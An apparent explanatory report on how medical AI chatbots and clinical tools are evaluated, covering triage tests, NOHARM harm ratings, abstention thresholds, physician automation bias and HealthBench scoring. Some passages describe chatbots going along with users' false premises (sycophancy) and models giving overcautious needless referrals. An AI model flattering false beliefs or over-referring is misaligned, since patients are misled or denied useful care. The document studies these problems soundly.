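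The experiment ran from August to October 2024, so the models were old by the time the results appeared in February 2026. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI made this point to NPR and said it had since corrected some of the problems. Newer models have better medical judgement and may ask better questions. But the 2024 models named the right condition about 95% of the time when they had all the facts, so their knowledge of conditions wasn't the main obstacle. The participants were also healthy people imagining an illness for a small payment. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or be too frightened to describe it well.

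The team also replaced the participants with LLMs that played patients. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants, and the scenarios on which they did poorly were largely different from those that were hard for people. This is also a reason for caution about AgentClinic, whose patients are models too. Physicians can also fail to benefit from good AI advice, as the next section explains.

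### How ChatGPT Health judged urgency

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its health service for the public, on January 7, 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) reports a test, begun two days later, of the service's triage, or how urgently it decides a person needs care. The researchers used 60 cases written by clinicians. Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. The researchers entered all 960 versions and had the service choose one of four levels of care for each.

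Half of the cases had a single correct level.

| Correct level of care | Number of cases | Responses that chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health did worst on the most and least urgent cases. In 33 of the 64 responses about emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. In 83 of the 128 responses about people who could stay at home, it recommended too much care, usually a doctor's appointment. It didn't send any of these people to the emergency department.

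The 52% failure rate in emergencies, which news reports concentrated on, came from four cases covering only two illnesses, each with and without test results. A worsening asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The other five involved diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic, and all came from the version with laboratory results. In one of them, ChatGPT Health called the patient's potassium and creatinine "reassuring", although the other results showed that he had the condition. In a separate test, it recommended emergency care in all 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and a torn aorta. It therefore seems to recognize textbook emergencies and to have more trouble with conditions that aren't yet severe but could quickly become so.

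Irrelevant information also interfered with referral. In one case, a 27-year-old man had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 versions without blood test results but in none of the 16 that added normal results, even though normal blood tests don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. The banner appeared in only four of the 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts.

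An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to DHInsights, the company said it designed the service for conversations with follow-up questions. This is a fair criticism of the method, because the prompt required the service to pick a level even if it would normally ask something first. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that their cases were clear and complete, and that results were unlikely to be better with the partial information that real users give. In the UK experiment, more than half of the first messages left out something important, which supports their reply.

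### The same cases in other formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested the objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). They ran the 60 original cases through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used only the basic version of each case, and changed how it was worded and how the model had to answer. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because OpenAI doesn't offer it in Australia, where they work.

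The format made little difference to accuracy across all 60 cases (78.7% to 84.4%), but it made a large difference for the four emergencies.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergency responses under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | One of four letters | 20.8% |

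The format closest to ordinary use, a patient's message with a free-text answer, had the highest rate of supposed failures. This undermines OpenAI's defence less than it first appears to, because every one of those answers recommended care within 24 to 48 hours, and most were more urgent than that timeframe suggests. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis and no test results, the models typically advised checking blood sugar and ketones now, seeing someone the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. Two LLM judges had to assign this advice one of the four levels, and they generally scored it as less than an emergency. A physician who reviewed two of these answers considered them safe.

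The physician also disputed the medical judgment that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, clearly needed the emergency department. If the physician is right, most of the 33 errors attributed to ChatGPT Health weren't errors. But the original three physicians agreed closely on their ratings and cited guidelines for them, so one dissenting reviewer doesn't settle the question.

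Fraile Navarro and colleagues also measured how the models handled missing information. About 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient had to check or report, and 37% included at least one question. Questions appeared in 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers but only 17% of Claude Opus 4.6's. Newer models therefore detect missing information at least some of the time, but they often respond with a conditional plan, such as "go now if your glucose is above 250", and leave the patient to apply it. Participants in the UK experiment found it difficult to apply advice correctly. Neither triage study tested whether the final advice is right after the patient answers the model's questions.

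The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. It comes from two illnesses, one of them disputed, and from a service that ran on GPT-5 mini, a small model that OpenAI has long since surpassed. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the basic version of only one of the four emergency cases.

More recent models still miss some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* collected 150 responses about respiratory problems from each of three chatbots. Under-triage occurred in 4.7% of responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 9.3% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% from Grok 4.1. Among the 50 high-risk responses from each model, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%.

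### Sensitivity to wording

An agent's advice can change when the user describes the same problem in different words. In the UK experiment, two participants had the same scenario, a bleed around the brain that causes a sudden, severe headache. They sent very similar messages, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Riddle reports that the first wrote "the worst headache I've ever had", a phrase that doctors learn to treat as a warning sign. The second left it out and had no way of knowing that it mattered. A doctor would have asked how quickly the headache came on and how bad it was.

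Changes with no medical meaning can have a large effect on some models. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, tested MedGemma, Google's medical LLM, on 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. When they shuffled the answer options, the smaller version changed its answer 59.1% of the time. In one example, it chose option B both before and after the shuffle, although B was now a different blood vessel. That version has only four billion parameters and got fewer than half of the questions right before the shuffle, so it often lacked the knowledge to answer consistently.

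Larger models can be just as sensitive to format in particular cases. In an earlier experiment with their own description of an asthma attack, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same facts to five models 25 times in each of two formats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care all 25 times when it answered in free text, but never when it had to choose a letter. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash changed almost as much, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. In the original emergency cases, by contrast, choosing a letter helped. Developers can't assume one format is always safer, so they have to test the format their users will see.

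### Agreement with a false premise

Users also include assumptions in their questions. The woman might write, "My friend takes ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets, so it must be fine, but how much can I take?" A good answer corrects the assumption before it mentions a dose, but LLMs tend to go along with what the user seems to believe, which is called sycophancy.

Ramaswamy and colleagues measured a mild form of this by adding comments such as "My friend said it's nothing serious" to half of the versions of each case. When two levels of care were acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with a comment and 3.3% of those without. But nearly all the shifts that followed a comment stayed within the acceptable range. Some comments raised a false alarm instead of giving false reassurance, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. The comments had no significant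 effect in cases with one correct level, so a friend's opinion seems to influence the model mainly when the decision is already close.

Questions that contain popular myths cause more trouble. Houston (2026) reported in the Irish Times article *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* that a fifth of answers from five chatbots were "highly problematic". The chatbots and the figure match a *BMJ Open* paper by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues, which BMJ Group summarizes in *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. In February 2025, the researchers put 50 questions to each of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, meaning that a person who followed the advice without professional guidance could choose an ineffective treatment or come to harm.

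The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and the researchers designed them to push the chatbots towards misinformation. One example was "Which supplements are best for overall health?", which assumes that a healthy person needs supplements. Open-ended questions like this produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. A yes-or-no question, such as whether 5G causes cancer, gives the chatbot an obvious chance to answer no.

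The chatbots probably had search turned off. BMJ Group's summary doesn't specify this, but it quotes the researchers' explanation that chatbots by default "do not access real-time data". The models were also very old, and *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists the ChatGPT version as 3.5, which dates from 2022. The study is therefore weak evidence about agents that search, and its 50% failure rate is a poor guide to ordinary use because the questions were deliberately difficult.

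### Measuring confidence

To decide when to stop and refer, an agent needs an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage. This is useful if the percentages are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of answers given with 80% confidence are correct. But the model generates the number the same way as the rest of its text, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that it changes with the prompt. The tone of an answer is an even worse guide. Tiller and colleagues found that the chatbots almost always sounded certain, and one participant in the UK experiment justified a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

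Developers who can see the model's internal probabilities can also compare those it gives to the letters A to D in a multiple-choice question, and treat a narrow lead as a sign of doubt. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that picking the most probable letter raised the small MedGemma's accuracy from 47.6% to 51.8%, so the probabilities held information that its written answers had lost. Comparing probabilities is harder for a paragraph of advice, because many wordings can have the same meaning.

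A third method is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. Sadanandan and Behzadan gave MedGemma 1,000 questions with the options in four different orders. The agreement rate was 70%, and taking the majority answer raised accuracy from 45.1% to 49.0%. An agent could look up or refer the questions on which its answers differ.

Checking whether a model's answers agree can't detect an error that the model makes every time. For the asthma case without test results, ChatGPT Health recommended care within 24 to 48 hours in 15 of the 16 versions (94% agreement). If the original physicians were right that this was an emergency, a rule to refer cases below 90% agreement would have missed the error. For the ketoacidosis case with test results, the service recommended emergency care in 11 of 16 versions (69%), so the same rule would have referred the case.

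All three methods are also weaker when the question is incomplete. A model may, with good reason, assign 99% confidence to the claim that a few days of ibuprofen is safe for most adults on some kind of blood pressure tablet, and give that answer ten times out of ten. But the uncertainty is about which tablets this woman takes. An agent has to estimate how likely the advice is to be right for her. One way is to check whether the advice would change if she were older or had weak kidneys.

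### Choosing when to decline

Abstention means declining to answer, or referring the user to a clinician, because the evidence or the model's confidence is insufficient. The usual method is to set a threshold and abstain whenever confidence falls below it. The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a needless referral. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the agent should answer when

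(1 − p) × cost of a wrong answer < cost of a referral

which is the same as

p > 1 − (cost of a referral / cost of a wrong answer)

If a wrong answer is five times as bad as a referral, the agent should answer when it is more than 80% sure. If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad, the threshold rises to 95%. The threshold should therefore be higher for a question about taking ibuprofen with failing kidneys than for one about a mild cold.

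Suppose an agent gets 1,000 questions and would answer 100 of them wrongly. It declines the 200 it is least sure about, including 60 it would have answered wrongly. It then makes 40 errors in 800 answers, so its error rate falls from 10% to 5%. The table also shows a stricter threshold, at which the agent declines another 200 questions, including 20 it would have answered wrongly.

| Questions declined | Errors among the answers given | Error rate | Correct answers withheld |
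|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 of 1,000 | 10% | 0 |
| 200 | 40 of 800 | 5% | 140 |
| 400 | 20 of 600 | 3.3% | 320 |

The first 200 refusals prevent 60 errors but withhold 140 correct answers, or about two for each error prevented. The next 200 prevent only 20 errors and withhold 180 correct answers, or nine for each. The benefit also depends on how well the agent's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the agent declined 200 questions at random, it would avoid about 20 errors, and the error rate among the questions it answered would stay at 10%.

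An agent can easily achieve a low error rate by refusing often, so a developer who reports one should also report how many questions the agent answered.

Chatbots seem to refuse too rarely. In the *BMJ Open* study, they refused only two of the 250 questions, although about half of the answers were problematic. Both refusals came from Meta AI, on questions about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. The newer models in the respiratory study behaved similarly. Of the 17 ChatGPT-5.5 responses without an acceptable triage recommendation, 15 recommended a level of care that was too low or too high, and only two gave no explicit recommendation. For Grok 4.1, six of 37 such responses gave no explicit recommendation. Even these few omissions may have been oversights rather than deliberate refusals.

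### The cost of needless referral

Referral is only safe if the person can act on it. The KFF poll found that many people use chatbots because care is expensive or hard to get. Some of them will hear "see your doctor" as no answer. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, told NPR that advice from these tools is "substantially better than nothing", according to Riddle. Adam Rodman, who studies medical AI at Harvard, discourages people from using them to judge emergencies but recommends them for preparing for an appointment or understanding one afterwards. These positions are compatible because a wrong answer does much more harm in an emergency.

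Needless referrals also use up appointments that other patients need. At the rate that Ramaswamy and colleagues measured, if 1,000 people who could safely stay at home followed ChatGPT Health's advice, about 650 would seek care, mostly at a doctor's office. Each would lose time and perhaps money, and some would have unnecessary tests. The three newer chatbots recommended too much care in only 5% to 7% of their responses about respiratory problems, but those responses also covered sicker patients, so the rates aren't directly comparable. People who often get unnecessary warnings may also start to ignore necessary ones.

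An agent can reduce these problems by making the referral specific. The woman with back pain can't tell from "Consult a healthcare professional" whom to contact or how soon. The agent could instead tell her to show a pharmacist her tablets before she takes any ibuprofen. She can usually do that without an appointment, so a needless referral for this question would be little trouble for her.

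## Potentially harmful advice and how physicians use it

When a physician asks the question, they may catch bad advice before it hurts a patient. How much this protects patients depends on how often the advice is dangerous and how often the physician notices. NOHARM, a test by researchers at Stanford, Harvard and other institutions, measures the danger in detail, and its latest version also examines what physicians do with the advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) published the first version, *First, do NOHARM*, in December and revised it so heavily in July 2026 that figures from the two versions shouldn't be mixed.

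### Cases, actions and ratings

The cases came from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary-care physician writes to a specialist about a patient and gets written advice back. Three physicians searched several thousand recent consultations for varied cases with enough detail and clinical significance. Specialists then reviewed the candidates, and a single rejection excluded a case. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. The researchers also made ten altered versions of each case, 1,000 in total, with changes that shouldn't affect the advice.

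In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. Her skin turned blue, and her blood pressure and heart rate became unstable. She recovered and wanted to continue treatment, with her next dose due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling that dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and extra medicines to prevent a reaction. The paper presents Gemini's answer as the weaker one.

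To score such answers, the researchers compiled a list of good and bad actions an adviser might suggest. Eight LLMs proposed 17,278 actions, and a physician merged the duplicates with help from two models, leaving 4,249. Three physicians from a panel of 29 then rated each action independently, for a total of 12,747 ratings.

The scale runs from 1 to 9 and combines appropriateness with the severity of possible harm. Ratings of 1 to 3 mean the action is inappropriate, with 1 for actions that could do the most harm. Ratings of 4 to 6 mean the balance of benefit and harm is uncertain. Ratings of 7 to 9 mean the action is appropriate and leaving it out could cause mild (7), moderate (8) or severe (9) harm.

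For 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, all three ratings fell within a three-point range. This is a loose measure of agreement, because ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement even though one physician expects mild harm from omitting the action and another expects severe harm. The figure is therefore stronger evidence that the physicians agreed on whether to take an action than that they agreed on how harmful omitting it would be.

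### The severity-weighted score

The main score, F1, combines precision and recall. Each action has a weight of 1, 8 or 24, depending on whether getting it wrong could cause mild, moderate or severe harm.

precision = weight of appropriate recommendations / weight of all recommendations on the list

recall = weight of appropriate recommendations / weight of all appropriate actions

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

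Suppose the 74-year-old woman's doctor asks a kidney specialist why her creatinine has risen since she began taking ibuprofen alongside her tablets. The list contains three appropriate actions: stop the ibuprofen (24), repeat the kidney test within a week (8) and offer paracetamol (1). It also contains one inappropriate action, a scan with a contrast dye that can strain weak kidneys (8).

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
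|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the test and offer paracetamol | 9/9 = 100% | 9/33 = 27% | 43% |
| Stop ibuprofen, repeat the test and order the scan | 32/40 = 80% | 32/33 = 97% | 88% |

The answer with perfect precision contains no bad advice, but it leaves her taking the drug that is damaging her kidneys. Without the weights, it would score higher, 80% to 67%.

In the real scoring, uncertain actions count for a third, and a partly correct recommendation, such as the right drug at the wrong dose, gets half credit. An LLM judge matches each answer to the list, and it agrees with human graders about as well as they agree with one another. Only recommendations on the list count towards precision, so a dangerous suggestion that none of the eight LLMs had proposed could go unscored.

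### How often the advice could do severe harm

The systems made at least one error with the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Answering every case with only reassurance would have resulted in a severe error in 37% of them.

A purely reassuring answer made severe errors in 37% of cases, almost entirely by omission, so roughly that share of cases must have included an action that the specialists considered essential. In the other cases, a model could hardly make a severe omission, however little it recommended. The worst system made severe errors in about two-thirds as many cases as the reassuring answer, which had no medical content.

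The four clinical AI tools, LiSA (from the medical reference company AMBOSS), Doximity Ask, Glass Health and OpenEvidence, had the lowest rates of severe error. All four use retrieval. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) reports a severe error rate of 2.9% and an F1 of 86.15% for LiSA, and claims it came first. *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*, a post by Doximity's head of medical AI, Mullie (2026), claims first place for Doximity Ask. Neither claim means much, because the differences among the four tools weren't statistically significant.

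Some of the gap between clinical tools and general-purpose models may come from how they were prompted. General-purpose models needed a prompt asking for a complete plan to reach their best scores, while the clinical tools did about as well without one. Other studies have ranked general-purpose models above clinical tools, and the next section covers this conflict.

Every model scored lower on the altered cases than on the originals, although the clinical tools' scores fell less. A physician can't know which version of a case she is typing, so a score on the original wording overstates how reliable the advice will be.

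### Why omissions dominate

The test itself accounts for part of the imbalance between omissions and commissions. In the first version, Wu and colleagues included a program that picked actions at random, and omissions made up 63.9% of its severe errors, compared with 76.6% for LLMs. Omissions therefore make up a larger share of LLMs' severe errors than chance would predict, but the difference is smaller than the 76.6% alone suggests. In the July version, omissions made up a larger share of severe errors in weaker models.

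Caution can make a model's advice less safe. The first version also measured how much models avoided recommendations of uncertain value, and the safest models scored in the middle of the range. Prompting models to be less restrained made advice safer from GPT-5, which recommended little, but less safe from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already recommended a lot. Training a model to make only recommendations it can firmly defend may remove more advice that patients need than bad advice.

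Longer lists of recommendations cost more money, which NOHARM doesn't measure because its raters considered only medical harm to the patient. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Cheng, 2026) reports that, in a study of 200 cases, the tests and referrals LLMs recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those of physicians.

A second model can catch some omissions. The researchers tried having a model revise its own answer, having a different model revise it, and merging several independent answers. Answers revised by a different model scored 2.6 points higher than self-revised ones, probably because two copies of the same model tend to overlook the same things.

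### What the harm rates mean

"Potential for severe harm" describes what the raters thought could happen if someone followed the advice exactly and did nothing else. No patient received care based on these answers. A rate of 24.6% doesn't mean that a quarter of patients would suffer severe harm, because the physician might already have planned the missing test, the pharmacist might catch the wrong dose, or the patient might escape harm by chance. The researchers describe the rates as indicators for a selected set of cases, not as estimates of how often harm would occur in practice.

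Primary-care physicians had found these questions hard enough to send to a specialist, so the error rate for routine questions is probably lower. But most of the questions concerned outpatient problems of low urgency, and the results may not hold for hospital patients. Specialists made small changes in 61% of the cases, adjusting the recommendations or filling in missing details, and a working physician's question may not have been edited this way. The agent also couldn't ask questions or open the chart, and the ratings reflect how academic medical centres practise.

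The first version covered 31 LLMs, two of them clinical tools. It had no altered cases and scored safety, completeness and restraint separately. Its highest rate of severe error was 22.2%, but its rates aren't comparable with July's because the researchers must have changed how they classify severe errors. On the same 100 cases, the reassurance-only answer failed about 29% of the time in the first version and 37% in July. The first version also compared the models with ten internists, who worked on 30 of the cases without AI. The best model scored 9.7 points higher than the internists for safety, and the weakest scored 19.2 points lower.

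The sharpest outside criticism came from Daniel Nadler, the chief executive of OpenEvidence, which was one of the competitors in the test. He told Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*, that the study lacked peer review and that a rigorous method wouldn't allow "re-tests" of AI systems on request. The paper reports testing one unnamed product twice, because its operator said it was in the middle of an update, and gives both results. To check for memorized answers, the researchers kept 70% of the cases private and built two systems that deliberately exploited the public ones. Both did nearly perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones, and none of the evaluated systems showed that pattern. This check addresses memorization better than it addresses whether a second attempt was fair.

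Eric Topol, a cardiologist who co-chairs Doximity's physician review programme, told Lazarus that omissions should be "as close to zero as possible". The article puts omissions' share at 76.6%, the figure from the first version. Several NOHARM researchers have consulted for Google, though Google's models didn't rank first.

*No-Harm-Jury (2026)* objects that the method requires several physicians to rate dozens of actions for every new case, and proposes using a panel of LLMs instead. But the panel could miss the same things as the models it grades, which is a serious drawback because the most common severe errors are omissions.

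### Physicians with AI help

In April 2026, Wu and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with 101 practising physicians, nearly all in internal, family or emergency medicine. Each wrote management plans for six NOHARM cases, two under each of three conditions:

- **Conventional resources:** internet search and medical references, but no AI.
- **AI-assisted:** a chat window connected to GPT-5.4.
- **Any resource:** whatever the physician wanted, including commercial clinical tools.

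Every physician worked under all three conditions (a crossover design), so a few unusually good physicians couldn't skew the comparison. The experiment produced 606 plans, 202 per condition, and the LLM judge scored them the same way it scored the models' answers.

AI help improved the physicians' scores. The main analysis grouped plans by assigned condition, whether or not the physician used the chat window, so the gain can't simply reflect better physicians choosing to use AI. But the physicians who used AI scored below many AI systems working alone, and they often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them.

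The physicians also thought of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed. The researchers calculated that if each physician had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plan, the combined plans would have scored higher than GPT-5.4 alone. The loss therefore came from how the physicians combined GPT-5.4's ideas with their own. They sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more didn't score higher.

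Some of the omissions may have been reasonable. A physician might leave out a routine step that she would take anyway, or reject a test that the raters favoured. But physicians and models received nearly identical instructions, so the models were not specially prompted to be thorough. The volunteers were recruited through social media and academic mailing lists, and almost half already used AI often or daily. Physicians with less experience of AI might benefit either more or less from it.

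In a press release, OpenEvidence (2026) emphasized that physicians who could use any tool chose its product for 22.3% of their plans and all other outside chatbots combined for 19.8%. It also advised taking the study's benchmark results "with a grain of salt". The usage figures show which tool physicians preferred, but not whether they had good reasons.

Earlier trials found a similar gap between physicians with AI and AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to an LLM. Those with access scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without scored 74%, while the LLM alone scored 16 points more than the group without access, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a newer trial, by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians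 improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

### Trusting too much and too little

A physician can ignore good advice (under-reliance) or accept bad advice (over-reliance). Average accuracy doesn't show how often either happens, because a tool that corrects many mistakes and introduces a few still raises the average. Reducing one can increase the other. For example, telling physicians to be more sceptical should protect them from bad advice, but it may also lead them to discard more of the good advice that the physicians in NOHARM were already leaving out.

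*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the answer from CORA, a search agent built on Llama-4, and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

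The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Whether they followed CORA depended heavily on what they thought of its citations.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
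| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Citations helped physicians accept good advice, but when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians who had the right answer usually gave it up. The cited passage might discuss the right disease or drug without showing that the answer was correct. Citation checks find the same weakness in search agents, and physicians who had read the passages still missed it.

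The 35% is based on only 23 decisions. The researchers also didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so the questions with misleading citations may have been harder. The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering alone.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial in Pakistan, gives firmer evidence that bad advice causes errors. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice for three of the cases.

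The physicians with flawed advice scored 14 points lower after statistical adjustment. That average includes their three cases with sound advice, so the drop in the flawed cases alone was probably close to twice as large. Physicians could ignore the advice, but about 70% used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The flawed advice came in half of the group's cases, which is more often than current tools give it, and the trial had no group without AI. The trial therefore can't show that physicians would do better without the tool, only that training and the freedom to ignore the advice didn't protect them from the tool's mistakes.

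Experience only partly protects physicians from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a mammography experiment in which the most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of images correctly when a supposed AI suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The size of the effect may differ for written advice, since weighing it is a different task from reading an image. Experts can also reject good advice. Medical Economics reports that highly trained people, including physicians, are the most inclined to override algorithms, even ones known to be more accurate.

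### Physician review as a safeguard

Companies and regulators often treat physician review as the main protection against bad advice. Lazarus reports that in January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration relaxed its rules for decision-support tools whose reasoning physicians can check independently. Most state laws on medical AI passed in 2026 require a person to approve an AI-assisted decision before it reaches a patient.

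Counts from Chanda and colleagues allow a rough test of how well physician review protects against wrong answers. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. Physicians were right in 48 of those 92 before seeing CORA's answer and in 31 afterward. Their review therefore stopped about a third of CORA's errors, but seeing its answer made them less accurate on these decisions.

Omissions are probably harder to catch than CORA's wrong answers, because a multiple-choice question shows the right answer among the options. A doctor who is advised only to repeat the kidney test and offer paracetamol has to realize on her own that the patient should also stop taking ibuprofen, and such gaps are even harder to spot outside her specialty. Review still helps somewhat, since NOHARM's physicians supplied some actions that GPT-5.4 had missed.

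The American Medical Association now argues that physicians should not bear all the responsibility for clinical AI. In a November brief, it assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organizations (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

If physicians stopped a third of the severe errors in NOHARM's cases, as they did with CORA's wrong answers, the worst system's rate would fall from 24.6% to about 16%. That is still more than five times the best system's rate without review, 2.9%. Physicians would have to catch 88% of the worst system's severe errors to match the best system. The share they actually catch will vary with the physician, the question and the time available, but neither Chanda and colleagues' study nor the trial in Pakistan suggests that it is close to 88%.

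## Comparisons of clinical AI tools with general-purpose models

If physicians catch only some of an AI system's mistakes, it matters which system they use. NOHARM found the fewest severe errors in clinical AI tools. Two studies from June 2026 compared such tools with general-purpose models on real questions from clinicians and reached opposite conclusions. How researchers grade free-form answers helps explain why.

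### Grading free-form answers

With a rubric, an answer's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could earn. A short rubric for the ibuprofen question might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with these tablets can harm the kidneys | +10 | Yes | Yes |
| Tells her to ask a pharmacist or doctor first | +7 | Yes | Yes |
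| Mentions paracetamol | +3 | No | Yes |
| Gives a dose of ibuprofen anyway | −8 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 17/20 = 85% | 12/20 = 60% |

A rubric measures only what its writers anticipated. If Answer A also told the woman to stop taking lisinopril, it would still score 85%, because no criterion covers that mistake. Longer answers also tend to meet more criteria, so some tests adjust for length.

In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two unlabelled answers to the same question and picks the better one. This allows a physician grader to penalize mistakes that nobody anticipated. But graders may also favor an answer for its length or polish, and the result shows only which answer is better, even if both are unsafe.

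An LLM judge can grade answers against a rubric or pick the better of two, and it can process thousands of answers cheaply. With a rubric, it mainly checks whether an answer contains a particular statement. When it compares two answers, it relies on its own medical knowledge and preferences, so it may favour answers that resemble its own.

### HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

OpenAI's *HealthBench* is the best-known medical test that grades replies with rubrics. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 grading criteria written by 262 physicians from 60 countries. The model writes the next reply in each conversation, and an LLM judge checks it against the criteria for that conversation. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and whether the reply follows instructions.

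The test no longer separates models well. *InclusionMed* (2026), a November project that independently reruns medical benchmarks, tried it on eight models, from leading ones to much smaller ones. Their scores had a standard deviation of no more than 4 points out of 100, so the project dropped the test.

OpenAI released a harder successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. It contains 525 conversations between clinicians and a model about patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research. About a third come from physicians who were looking for the models' weaknesses, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI also overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

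| Author of the replies | Score, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians with web access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

ChatGPT for Clinicians is a free version of ChatGPT that OpenAI offers to verified US clinicians, and it can search medical literature. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports that physicians answered questions in their own specialty and had unlimited time.

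OpenAI built both the winning product and the test. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says it uses both HealthBench tests to measure its progress and turns physicians' feedback on its models' answers into rubrics. Models developed around one idea of a good answer should do well on a test built around the same idea, even if they never see the test questions. The physicians who answered the test questions had no such preparation, and one who wrote three correct sentences to a colleague may have missed several criteria that a fuller reply would meet.

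The rubric may not fully explain the physicians' low score, though. In another comparison that OpenAI ran, a separate panel of physicians compared its models' replies with those other physicians had written without AI. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, above the physicians.

Models have improved since April. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 in July, according to LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional*, which cautions that OpenAI and Anthropic score the test differently, so their published figures aren't comparable. *InclusionMed* avoided that problem by running every model itself, eight times per conversation, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. It reports these scores by type of task:

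| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Median of ten leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating with patients | 82.0 | 69.8 | 64.4 | 69.1 |
| Clinical decisions | 63.6 | 59.5 | 52.8 | 55.5 |
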